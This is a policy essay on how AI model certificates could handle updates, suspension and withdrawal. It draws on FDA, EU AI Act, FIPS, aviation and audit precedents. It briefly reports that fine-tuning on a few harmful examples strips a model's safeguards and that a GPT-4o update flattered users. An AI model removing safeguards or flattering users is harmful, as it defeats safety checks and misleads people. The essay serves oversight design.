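Tern updates Petrel about every two and a half weeks. If each update cancelled Petrel's certificate, Skerry could hardly reissue it before the next one. But if the certificate stayed valid through every update, it would soon describe a model that nobody used. A scheme therefore needs rules for deciding which changes matter, and a way to withdraw the certificate when the model no longer meets the requirements.

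### Changes approved in advance

In the United States, makers of medical devices must generally file a new submission with the FDA each time they significantly modify a device, as McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains. This works for a heart valve, which may stay the same for years, but not for software that its maker wants to retrain every few months. The FDA therefore lets makers of AI devices submit a predetermined change control plan. According to Ropes & Gray (2024), a law firm, the FDA authorises the planned changes when it reviews the initial marketing application, so the manufacturer can make them later without filing a new one. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

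Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists what a plan should contain: the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. For example, the maker of software that looks for strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from more types of scanner, test each new version on 500 scans not used to develop it, and release the version only if it still catches 90% of strokes without raising more false alarms. If a version passed, hospitals would get it without the maker applying again; otherwise they would keep the old one. A change outside the plan can still require a new submission, as Mondaq notes, so the maker couldn't use this plan to add tumour detection.

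American law also keeps the baseline for comparing new devices from drifting. When a competitor seeks 510(k) clearance by claiming equivalence to a device with a change plan, the FDA compares the new device with the version it originally reviewed, before any planned changes.

Tern could write a similar plan for the document-sorting service. Tern might retrain Petrel monthly on new business documents, and release each update only if the filters still block 95% of 4,000 new hazardous requests and Petrel does no better than before on Skerry's cyber tests. Skerry should require Tern to compare each version with the last one Skerry fully tested, because comparing it only with the previous update would allow the same gradual drift as in a chain of 510(k) devices.

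These plans work best when the manufacturer can predict what a change will do. A stroke detector trained on more scans still only detects strokes, but retraining Petrel might give it an ability that nobody planned. A plan for a general-purpose model should probably cover only modest changes, with capability tests to check that they were modest.

### Substantial modification under the AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This means a change after release that the provider did not foresee in its original assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented from the start don't count as substantial modifications. The FDA takes a similar approach.

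A provider with a certificate from a notified body must tell that body before making any change that could affect the system's compliance or purpose. The body then decides whether the change needs only a supplement to the certificate or a new assessment of the system. In the European Commission's text of Article 44, a supplement is valid only as long as the certificate it supplements. A provider that assesses its own system makes this decision alone and has an incentive to call a change minor.

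Suppose the Act classed Petrel's document-sorting service as high-risk. Tern and Skerry might sort some common changes like this:

| Change | Could a plan cover it? | Substantial modification? | Skerry's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A corrected spelling mistake in the system prompt, Tern's standing instructions to Petrel | Yes | No | No action |
| A new system prompt that adds tax forms to the documents Petrel sorts | Yes, if Petrel then passes fixed tests | Probably not | Notice |
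| Retraining on newer business documents | Yes, with limits on the data and method | Not if planned; otherwise only if it affects compliance | Partial retest |
| Compression, which stores the weights less precisely to make Petrel cheaper to run | Yes, with fixed tests | Not if planned; otherwise only if it affects compliance | Partial retest |
| Tools for browsing the internet and sending email | No, because they break the certificate's conditions | Very likely | New certificate |
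| A customer's fine-tuning (further training on its own data) | No, because Tern doesn't control the data | Possibly; the customer would then take on the provider's duties | New certificate, in the customer's name |

The size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. Compression alters almost every weight but may barely change Petrel's answers, while one new line in the system prompt, such as an instruction to answer every question in full, could weaken its refusals. If Petrel fails the fixed tests after a "notice" change, Skerry should reclassify the change as one that requires a retest.

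Fine-tuning is the hardest case. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, could remove its safeguards. But under the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, a customer generally counts as the provider of a new model only if the customer's training uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. That threshold makes sense for deciding who has to document a model, but a certifier that relied on it would miss nearly every attempt to remove safeguards. If customers fine-tune Petrel on Tern's own servers, Tern could automatically run the safeguard test on each result and refuse to serve any that fail. Skerry could then certify that procedure once instead of issuing thousands of separate certificates.

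### A 30-day review and four models in seven weeks

Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, Carbon on 10 November and Hydrogen on 12 November (Constantin, *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*, 2026). It released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, on 18 November (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

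If each model had needed a 30-day review, the length set for the voluntary federal arrangement, Google would have had to submit Carbon on 11 October, Hydrogen on 13 October and Neon on 19 October to keep these dates. Reviewers would have had all three models at once for 22 days. A single team reviewing them one after another would have finished Neon on 9 January 2027, more than seven weeks late.

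With enough reviewers, a fixed one-month review delays each model without reducing the number released. Google would also have to stop changing each model a month before release, or submit any later changes for another check.

The certificates might not be useful for long. Reviewers would have spent 30 days on Argon, which the Gemini app used for 49 days before Neon replaced it. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Google had also released four of its cheaper Gemini Flash models in 106 days, the last two only three weeks apart.

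A certifying body could save time by fully reviewing the first model in a family and running only selected tests on the others. Skerry should still repeat the capability tests for every new model, because two models with nearly the same average score can differ greatly in one dangerous ability. Neon scored just one point higher than Carbon on Artificial Analysis' general index, but that isn't enough reason to skip those tests. Skerry should save time on things that a new model doesn't change, such as the locks on the server room.

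### Safer products without certificates

IT security has struggled with updates for decades, and a flaw called ROCA made the problem especially clear in October 2017. Researchers led from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found it in a software library that the German company Infineon supplied with its security chips. The library took a shortcut when generating cryptographic keys, which let an attacker calculate the secret half of a key from the public half alone. The researchers estimated that this would cost at most tens of thousands of dollars in rented computing for one common key length.

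Certifying bodies had approved products with this library under the international Common Criteria scheme and under FIPS 140, the American government's standard for cryptographic modules (the parts of a product that encrypt data and protect keys). 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) lists ROCA among several flaws in validated products and notes that a validation applies to one exact firmware version. An owner who replaced the flawed library could therefore have a safer product that no longer matched its certificate.

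Under FIPS 140, accredited laboratories test each module, and a joint American and Canadian programme reviews the results. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016) lists more than 1,000 active modules. Its entry for a Go programming language library gives a status, an end date in November 2031 and the condition that the certificate applies "when operated in approved mode". A sales engineer told 808bits that more than 90% of customers who buy one company's FIPS-enabled hardware run it with that mode switched off. If this second-hand figure is even roughly right, most of these customers are using a certified product outside the terms of its certificate.

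Validation is also slow. In April 2025, OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, added algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, reports that the certificate for them arrived about 19 months later. At Tern's pace, Petrel would have had about 35 updates in that time. Buyers may then have to wait for their suppliers to adopt the validated version. Some manufacturers build the library into their programs, so updating the computer's own copy doesn't update the one in those programs. By December 2026, only 23 of the 854 validation records that Hurst examined covered the main new algorithms.

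Lack of staff is part of the reason. In a presentation, Lawlor (2025) estimated that the programme had about 15 people, with 236 modules in process and seven validations issued in August and September. At that rate the queue would have taken more than five years to clear, though the programme planned faster reviews and hoped to have no queue by mid-2026.

A user called Tom.III described this dilemma on an OpenSSL mailing list. The project's certificate named version 3.0.0, but the current release was 3.0.7, and the user couldn't tell whether the fixes made in between affected the certified module. OpenSSL's *CVEs and the FIPS provider* now lists whether each flaw affects that module. Most of the flaws are outside it, so users can fix them without changing the certified code.

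Tern could try the same separation, but the filters are the parts of Petrel that most often need repair, and the certificate has to cover them. A better rule would let Tern repair a safeguard immediately and keep the certificate for, say, 14 days while Skerry tests the new version. Tern would have to send its own test results on the first day. To keep Tern from passing off ordinary updates as emergencies, the rule should apply only to changes that make the service more restrictive.

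A certificate can also lapse when the product has not changed. NIST announced years in advance that it would move every remaining certificate under the older FIPS 140-2 standard to a "Historical List" after 21 September 2026. Allison explains in *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux* that the modules keep running, but federal agencies "should not include" them in new purchases. AI schemes could use a similar status for a model that meets an old version of a standard. Existing customers would then have time to move, and new ones would know to choose something else.

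### From trigger to withdrawal

ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for bodies that certify products, sets out what a certifying body should do when a product stops meeting the requirements. Article 44 of the AI Act gives notified bodies similar duties in law.

In a hypothetical test in January 2027, Skerry's testers open ordinary customer accounts and send 1,000 new hazardous requests to the document-sorting service, one per message. Eighty get through, so the filters block 92%, below the 95% pass mark. Other triggers could be a complaint, an incident, a report from Tern, or Tern's failure to correct its change log by the 31 December deadline.

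Skerry now needs evidence that the fault is real. If the filters blocked 95% of such requests, about 50 of the 1,000 would get through, and 80 or more would get through in fewer than one in 10,000 tests. A result of 55 would be weak evidence of a fault. Skerry must also check which version answered the requests. If Tern had switched the service to Petrel 2.4, the problem would be that Tern was advertising a certificate for a version it no longer used.

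Once the body has confirmed a nonconformity, ISO/IEC 17065 allows it to keep the certificate in force with extra checks, narrow its scope, suspend it or withdraw it. If the body suspends the certificate, it must tell the client how to get it restored. Skerry suspends Petrel's certificate and gives Tern 14 days to repair the filters and pass a new test. Meanwhile, Tern must stop advertising the service as certified.

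Article 44 is more lenient because it lets a provider keep its certificate while it corrects a fault. The notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, in proportion to the problem, unless the provider makes the correction by a deadline the body sets. Leaving the certificate in place is reasonable for a gap in a change log, but if attackers are already using a hole in the filters, the deadline should be within hours.

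Tern can appeal. Article 44 requires an appeal procedure and a reasoned decision, and ISO/IEC 17065 requires that the appeal be handled by people who took no part in the original decision. Article 44 doesn't say whether a suspension stays in force during the appeal. I think it should if the fault is dangerous, because customers could otherwise trust broken filters for a few more weeks, which is worse than Tern losing some sales. For the same reason, Skerry should be willing to suspend a certificate on weaker evidence than it would need to withdraw one.

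If Tern misses the deadline or the repaired filters fail again, Skerry withdraws the certificate and changes its public register so that nothing implies Petrel is still certified. Article 45 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the German data protection firm DATUREX, also requires a notified body to tell other notified bodies which certificates it has refused, suspended or withdrawn. Customers are less likely to hear about a withdrawal, since few people check a register after buying something. Tern's service could check the certificate's status daily and warn customers if it changes, much as a web browser warns users about an expired security certificate.

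Withdrawing a certificate doesn't take the product off the market. A market surveillance authority can do that under the AI Act, and Skerry would have to rely on the authority if Tern kept selling a dangerous system.

### Directives, groundings and recalls

Aviation authorities can deal with a fault without cancelling the design's certificate. When the FAA finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect or repair the aircraft or restrict their use. Nobody may fly an aircraft that doesn't comply with the directive.

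The 737 MAX shows how hard it is to choose the right measure. Nine days after the Lion Air crash in October 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive telling airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. That December, an FAA analysis estimated that without a repair the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, according to the House committee's report on the 737 MAX.

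The Ethiopian Airlines crash followed on 10 March 2019. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the European Union did so the day after that. The FAA at first said it had no basis for grounding the aircraft, then grounded it on 13 March, citing new satellite data and evidence from the wreckage. It let the aircraft return to service in November 2020 under a directive that required new software and other changes.

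The FAA wanted evidence linking the two crashes before it acted. That would be a sensible standard for permanently withdrawing a certificate, but it was too demanding for a temporary measure, given the estimate the FAA already had. The equivalent mistake with Petrel would be to warn customers about a dangerous fault but leave the service running until somebody could prove that the fault had caused a second disaster.

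Medical device regulation usually relies on recalls, most of which manufacturers start themselves. A repair or software update can count as a recall, so the product isn't always removed. In November 2024, Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched FDA recall records to every AI device the agency had cleared (*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). Ren, Zheng and colleagues later studied a similar group of devices (*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

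| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI devices | 950 | 903 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Timing | 43.4% of 182 recall events came within 12 months of clearance | Median of 458 days from approval to recall |
| Clinical evidence | Odds of recall 2.8 times as high without reported validation | 7.8% recalled without a clinical study, 2.6% with one |

Lee and colleagues found that the share of recalls in the first year was about double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the 182 recall events. At the end of the study, 108 events were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

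These figures have limitations. Lee and colleagues counted a recall once for each device it covered, so a single recall could count as several events. They also left out software updates that weren't labelled as recalls, which manufacturers may use to fix many AI faults. Healthcare Brew (2025) reported that the US health department was "not able to confirm" the numbers. In Ren and colleagues' data, manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware but only 2.1% of standalone software, so some of the recalls may have had little to do with AI. The effect of clinical studies also looks smaller after adjustment for other differences. For one typical kind of device, their model estimated a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, with wide uncertainty.

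Still, both studies suggest that weak evidence before release is associated with more problems afterwards, and Lee and colleagues' results suggest that many of those problems appear early. Lee and colleagues propose clearances that lapse unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data, much like the provisional certificate Skerry could issue for Petrel. The timing is less encouraging for frontier models, because Tern would release about 28 updates in 458 days. A fault that took that long to emerge would probably be discovered in a version that nobody used any more, and Skerry would then need to find out which later versions had inherited it.

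### What withdrawal does to a model

A hosted model, which runs on its developer's servers, is easier to fix than an aircraft. Tern can change every customer's version of Petrel within minutes, without finding the owners or sending out mechanics. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI began to roll back an update to GPT-4o about three days after release because the new version flattered users too much.

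Tern should keep the last fully tested version of Petrel ready to run in case it needs to roll back, and Skerry should check that this version works with the current filters and tools. If the older version has the same fault, Tern must restrict the service or switch it off.

Switching a model off can also do harm. A hospital that uses Petrel to sort referral letters might have reassigned the staff who used to sort them. A model can be hard to remove simply because customers like it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days.

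Estonia faced a more serious version of this problem because the ROCA flaw affected about 750,000 of its national identity cards, which people used to sign documents and reach public services. The government learned of the flaw at the end of August 2017 but didn't suspend the cards' digital credentials until early November, by which time cardholders could install a repair. Nobody was known to have exploited the flaw, so the delay was defensible, but it left people relying on weak keys for two months.

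The more people depend on a model, the more reluctant a certifying body will be to withdraw its certificate, even though a fault in a popular model can do more damage. Skerry could reduce the pressure to leave a certificate in place by acting in stages. It could first bar new customers, then have Tern turn off the riskiest features, and give existing customers a deadline for leaving. It could also require hospitals and similar customers to keep a tested alternative. If a fault could help somebody start an epidemic, the scheme should instead require an immediate shutdown, and customers should know this before they sign.

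If Tern published Petrel's weights, Skerry could still withdraw the certificate, and owners could use the hash to check whether their copy was the faulty one. Tern could publish a repaired version and websites could delete the old file, but nobody could make the owners of existing copies install the repair. An airworthiness directive works because authorities know who owns each aircraft, while there is no register of who has downloaded a model. In early 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and somebody leaked them online within about a week. Meta asked websites to remove the copies but couldn't get them all back.

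A law against using uncertified weights would affect hospitals and banks, which obey such laws, much more than criminals. Open weights protect honest users from a sudden shutdown, and for most faults that may matter more than the ability to recall a model. But for a model above a dangerous capability threshold, a certifying body would have only one chance to get the decision right. Before publication, it should test the model with its safeguards removed and with further training, because some users will remove the safeguards. It should refuse a certificate if the result would be unacceptable in a product that nobody can recall.

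### When the issuer loses its own status

Skerry could lose its status even if Petrel had no fault. Suppose an authority discovers that Skerry's inspectors have been copying old test results into new reports. Article 36 of the AI Act, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 36 Changes to notifications*, requires the authority to restrict, suspend or withdraw a failing notified body's designation, depending on how serious the failure is. If the member state fails to act, the European Commission can do so itself under Article 37, according to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

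The authority must then examine how this affects the certificates the body has issued, and have the body suspend or withdraw any it should not have granted. If the body's designation is withdrawn, its other certificates can stay valid for nine months, but only if a national authority confirms that the systems pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them. The new body has 12 months to complete its assessment, and the national authority can extend the certificates in the meantime.

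A certifying body that closes down must warn its clients in advance, at least a year ahead if it planned the closure. In Mishcon de Reya's text of Article 36, its certificates can remain valid for nine months after it closes if another body takes them over and fully assesses the systems within that time.

This grace period is a sensible compromise for a product that changes slowly. Cancelling every certificate at once would punish careful companies for their assessor's misconduct and might shut down services that people need. But the grace period also means that customers may rely for months on the work of a body the authorities no longer trust. Petrel's certificate lasts only six months, so a nine-month grace period would outlast it. A replacement body could instead repeat the most important safeguard and capability tests within a few weeks and leave the rest for renewal.

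The harder problem is finding a replacement. If only four organisations can test frontier models and Skerry was responsible for a third of those models, the other three would have to take on half as much work again, on top of testing the new models developers submit. A scheme should therefore require Skerry to deposit its test records and methods with the regulator from the start, so that another body could take over without Skerry's cooperation.

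## What certification achieves compared with standards and audits alone

Certification costs more than a standard or an audit alone. Frontier AI is too new for there to be good evidence on whether the extra expense changes anyone's behaviour, so the best evidence comes from hiring software, websites, factories and other workplaces.

### Audits without a pass mark in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses an automated hiring tool must have it independently audited every year, publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the group selected most often. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Federal regulators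 generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum. An employer whose tool scored 0.3 could comply by publishing that figure, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for audit reports and notices to applicants from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

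The other 373 employers may not have broken the law by publishing no audit. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions, and employers judge this for themselves. Of 26 that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. An outsider can't distinguish an employer that has no tool from one that is withholding an unfavorable audit.

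Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study believed that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. These clients may have been following sound legal advice, since the fine for withholding an audit is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a low published ratio could help someone win a much larger discrimination case.

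Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, which covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. They found that missing demographic data could hide violations of the 0.8 rule. If 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women advance, the ratio is 0.84. But if another 20 women left the question about sex blank and none of them advanced, the true ratio is 0.7. The city's rules don't settle such matters. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave auditors to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

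Enforcement was weak too. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's consumer agency found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the state comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The comptroller's staff also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of them never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the agency accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full but declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints. The agency cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it would see little such evidence if complaints were misrouted as the test calls were.

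Certification would have fixed some of this by requiring a pass mark and giving applicants a public register where they could quickly check an employer. But if employers could still decide that they didn't need a certificate, a missing certificate would be as ambiguous as a missing audit is now. Most of the law's problems came from its scope and enforcement, and a certification law could easily have the same faults.

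### Privacy seals and the wrong applicants

In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified their privacy practices. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared certified and uncertified sites among roughly half a million popular ones. It measured trustworthiness using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software gave each site a fresh email address, counted the junk mail that followed, and scanned downloads for spyware.

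| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. Here about 17 in 10,000 trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 38 in 10,000 untrustworthy ones, so a careful customer should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing it. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for popularity and looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms.

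A lax issuer attracts bad applicants because they have the most to gain. Suppose a seal would bring Gannet's developer $500,000 in extra sales, but only $50,000 to Tern, which customers already trust. If the seal requires only an $8,000 fee and a questionnaire, both will want it, Gannet's developer more than Tern. If the issuer runs demanding tests, Tern might spend $30,000 to pass, while Gannet's developer would have to spend $1 million rebuilding its filters, so only Tern would apply.

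TRUSTe charged sites up to $7,999 a year and relied heavily on their self-assessments. Edelman cites a report of only two revocations in ten years. TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything. In its archived membership lists, the share of untrustworthy sites rose from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006 (judged by how the sites behaved at the time of the study). That fits Edelman's theory that later members can take advantage of the trust that reputable early members build up.

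TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful one had to change something first. The findings and the reply could both be true, because TRUSTe's rules allowed a site to send hundreds of emails a week, so a site could pass TRUSTe's assessment and fail SiteAdvisor's. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. But customers seem to have read the seal as a general sign of good conduct, and a seal that means much less than they think is a problem even if the issuer follows its own rules.

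The FTC (2015) approved a settlement with TRUSTe, which it had accused of skipping promised annual recertifications more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013.

A stricter competitor, BBBOnLine, did better. Only three of its 287 certified sites (about 1%) were untrustworthy, though that is too few cases to establish a real difference from uncertified sites. Its checks were slow, applications piled up, and it eventually closed the privacy programme to new applicants.

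### Certified management systems

ISO 14001, the environmental counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001, requires a system for managing a site's effects on the environment. *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) covers more than 3,000 American facilities that the Clean Air Act regulates as major sources of pollution. It found that facilities with an ISO 14001 certificate cut their emissions more than those without one, even though the standard's monitoring and sanctions are weak. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, by the same researchers, covers about 3,700 facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 also improved compliance with the law.

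The obvious worry is that well-run factories may be more likely to seek certificates and might have cut pollution anyway. Potoski and Prakash adjusted for each facility's past emissions and compliance, and for its decision to join, but no such adjustment is as convincing as random assignment. Nemati, Zheng and Hu, in *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, found a narrower effect among makers of transport equipment, with a reduction in on-site toxic releases only among the top 10% of emitters and none in off-site releases. Boiral, Guillaumie and colleagues (2017), in *Adoption and outcomes of ISO 14001*, reviewed 94 studies and found the literature repetitive in its methods and tending toward optimism.

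*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) examined OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety standard, using records from large certifying bodies and American injury data. It found that safer workplaces were more likely to get certified, and estimated that certification then reduced injuries and illnesses by a further 20%. Both the selection and the reduction help a buyer choosing a supplier, because both mean that certified suppliers are safer on average. If a government makes certification compulsory, it loses the benefit of selection, because everyone then has the certificate.

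The closest test of adding certification to an existing standard comes from Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's own code, which made outside certification mandatory for members from 2005. *Third‐Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

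One possible reason for the difference is that companies chose to get OHSAS 18001 certificates, while Responsible Care's members had to get theirs. A company may use the auditor's findings if it wants to improve, but ignore them if it wants only the certificate. If that is right, the good results for companies that volunteered overstate what a compulsory ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would do for reluctant AI developers.

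### Inspections without certificates

Inspectors can also check for violations without issuing a certificate. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces picked at random for inspection with 409 similar ones. Injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and their cost fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign of harm to jobs, sales or company survival.

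Only the inspected workplaces in the study were chosen at random, although it is often described as an experiment. The researchers didn't know which workplaces had been in the original draw, so they had to choose the comparison group by matching. For this reason the U.S. Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* rates the causal evidence as moderate.

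The same researchers then studied a federal inspection programme that chose among 13,251 dangerous workplaces by lottery. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that being chosen reduced serious injuries by 3% over about four years, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). This probably understates the effect of an inspection, because inspectors skipped a fifth of the chosen workplaces and visited 24% of those not chosen within three years. The published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%. An inspection cost the government about $3,400, or roughly $1,400 for each serious injury prevented.

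This is stronger evidence than any available for certificates, and it fits the Gujarat experiment, in which random rechecks were part of the package that made pollution auditors more honest. A regulator could run unannounced tests of Petrel in the same way, with or without a certificate, as long as it could penalise Tern based on the results. Johnson and colleagues also estimate that better targeting could have prevented up to twice as many injuries. An AI regulator should probably aim most of its tests at the riskiest services but keep some random, so that it can find out if it has misjudged which services are risky.

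### What certification costs

The first drawback of certification is delay. BBBOnLine's backlog and the 19-month wait for a certificate covering OpenSSL's new algorithms show what happens when there are too few staff to do careful assessments promptly. Provisional certificates and a fast process for certifying repairs would help, but a scheme also has to pay for enough assessors.

Certification fees are a greater burden for small firms. If a certificate costs $200,000, a developer with revenue of $500 million spends 0.04% of it, while a start-up with revenue of $2 million spends 10%. Large developers might welcome an expensive scheme for that reason. Subsidising small firms' fees from a common fund would be better than exempting those firms, which is simpler but would also exempt any dangerous models they release.

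Fixed methods can also narrow what assessors examine. New York law requires audits to measure bias by sex and race, so an auditor can comply fully without learning that a tool rejects disabled applicants. CDEI accepts that certification needs both robustness and flexibility. It recommends using schemes' results to improve them, for instance by removing certifying bodies that perform badly, which is possible only if someone collects those results.

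False reassurance is the most serious drawback of certification, because it can leave people worse off than having no certificate. TRUSTe's terms prohibited users from relying on its certifications, which people who read only the seal probably didn't know. Audits can also give false reassurance. Gerchick and colleagues quote early news coverage saying that New York's law made companies prove their software was free of racial and gender bias, when it only required them to publish some ratios. Edelman suggests making issuers liable for careless certificates and publishing complaints about certified sites. Both would help with AI. If Skerry had to pay for part of the damage when it passed a model without proper tests, it would have a reason to run them, though it would also charge more and might refuse difficult cases.

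### Choosing a tool

A standard is enough by itself when users can see for themselves whether a product follows it, or when everyone gains by following it. For example, if Tern gets a common file format for test results wrong, Skerry's software rejects the file, so Skerry can detect the error without a certificate.

An audit with published findings is more useful than a pass when the readers are experts, when specialists disagree about the pass mark, or when the product changes quickly. But New York's experience suggests that for such audits to be useful, the law must define who needs one, hiding a bad result must harm a company more than publishing it, and reports should go to a central archive. Gerchick and colleagues found employers replacing old audits with new ones at the same web address, which makes it hard to tell whether a tool has improved.

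A certificate is worth its cost when many buyers lack the expertise to interpret an audit and mistakes have serious consequences. The certified system must also not change substantially, the criteria must be agreed, the tests must be valid, the issuer must be independent, and it must be possible to apply sanctions in practice.

| Condition | Software that detects strokes on scans | A company's AI management system | A frontier model |
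|---|---|---|---|
| Stable object | Yes, if updates follow an approved plan | Mostly, since procedures change slowly | One version is, but its replacement may be weeks away |
| Agreed criteria | Largely: strokes caught and false alarms | Yes, in ISO/IEC 42001, but none for what models do | Few, and developers' thresholds differ |
| Valid tests | Yes, on patients like those the hospital treats | Auditors can verify procedures, but not that they make models safer | Good at finding a danger, poor at ruling one out |
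| Independent issuer | Yes, if a regulator decides | Partly, since the company chooses and pays | Few candidates, who need developers' cooperation |
| Usable sanction | Recall, or refusal of permission to sell | Loss of the certificate and perhaps some customers | Strong in the EU, weak in the United States |
| Sensible choice now | A certificate, required for sale | A voluntary certificate | Published audits and surprise tests, with short certificates for narrow claims |

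Stroke software meets the conditions most easily, but regulators need to enforce the third one. Recalls were more common among medical AI devices without reported clinical validation, so a regulator that accepts weak tests loses much of what makes stroke software an easy case.

A management-system certificate is probably worth buying if customers ask for it and would otherwise each send their own auditors. Studies of ISO 14001 and OHSAS 18001 give some reason to hope that certification also improves conduct. Those studies looked at organizations that volunteered, however, so the effect would probably be smaller if a government made certification compulsory.

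A frontier model falls short on nearly every condition for certification, but by less for some claims than others. Skerry could certify that one version's filters blocked 95% of a defined set of requests, because the object, the criterion and the test are all clear. It couldn't certify that the model "will not help anyone cause a catastrophe". Legislators could supply an independent issuer and a usable sanction fairly quickly, but valid tests depend on research, and a law can't set when that research will succeed. It makes sense to pass the law first, because surprise tests and published audits need the same assessors and powers as certification, and they are useful even while the tests are too weak to support a certificate.
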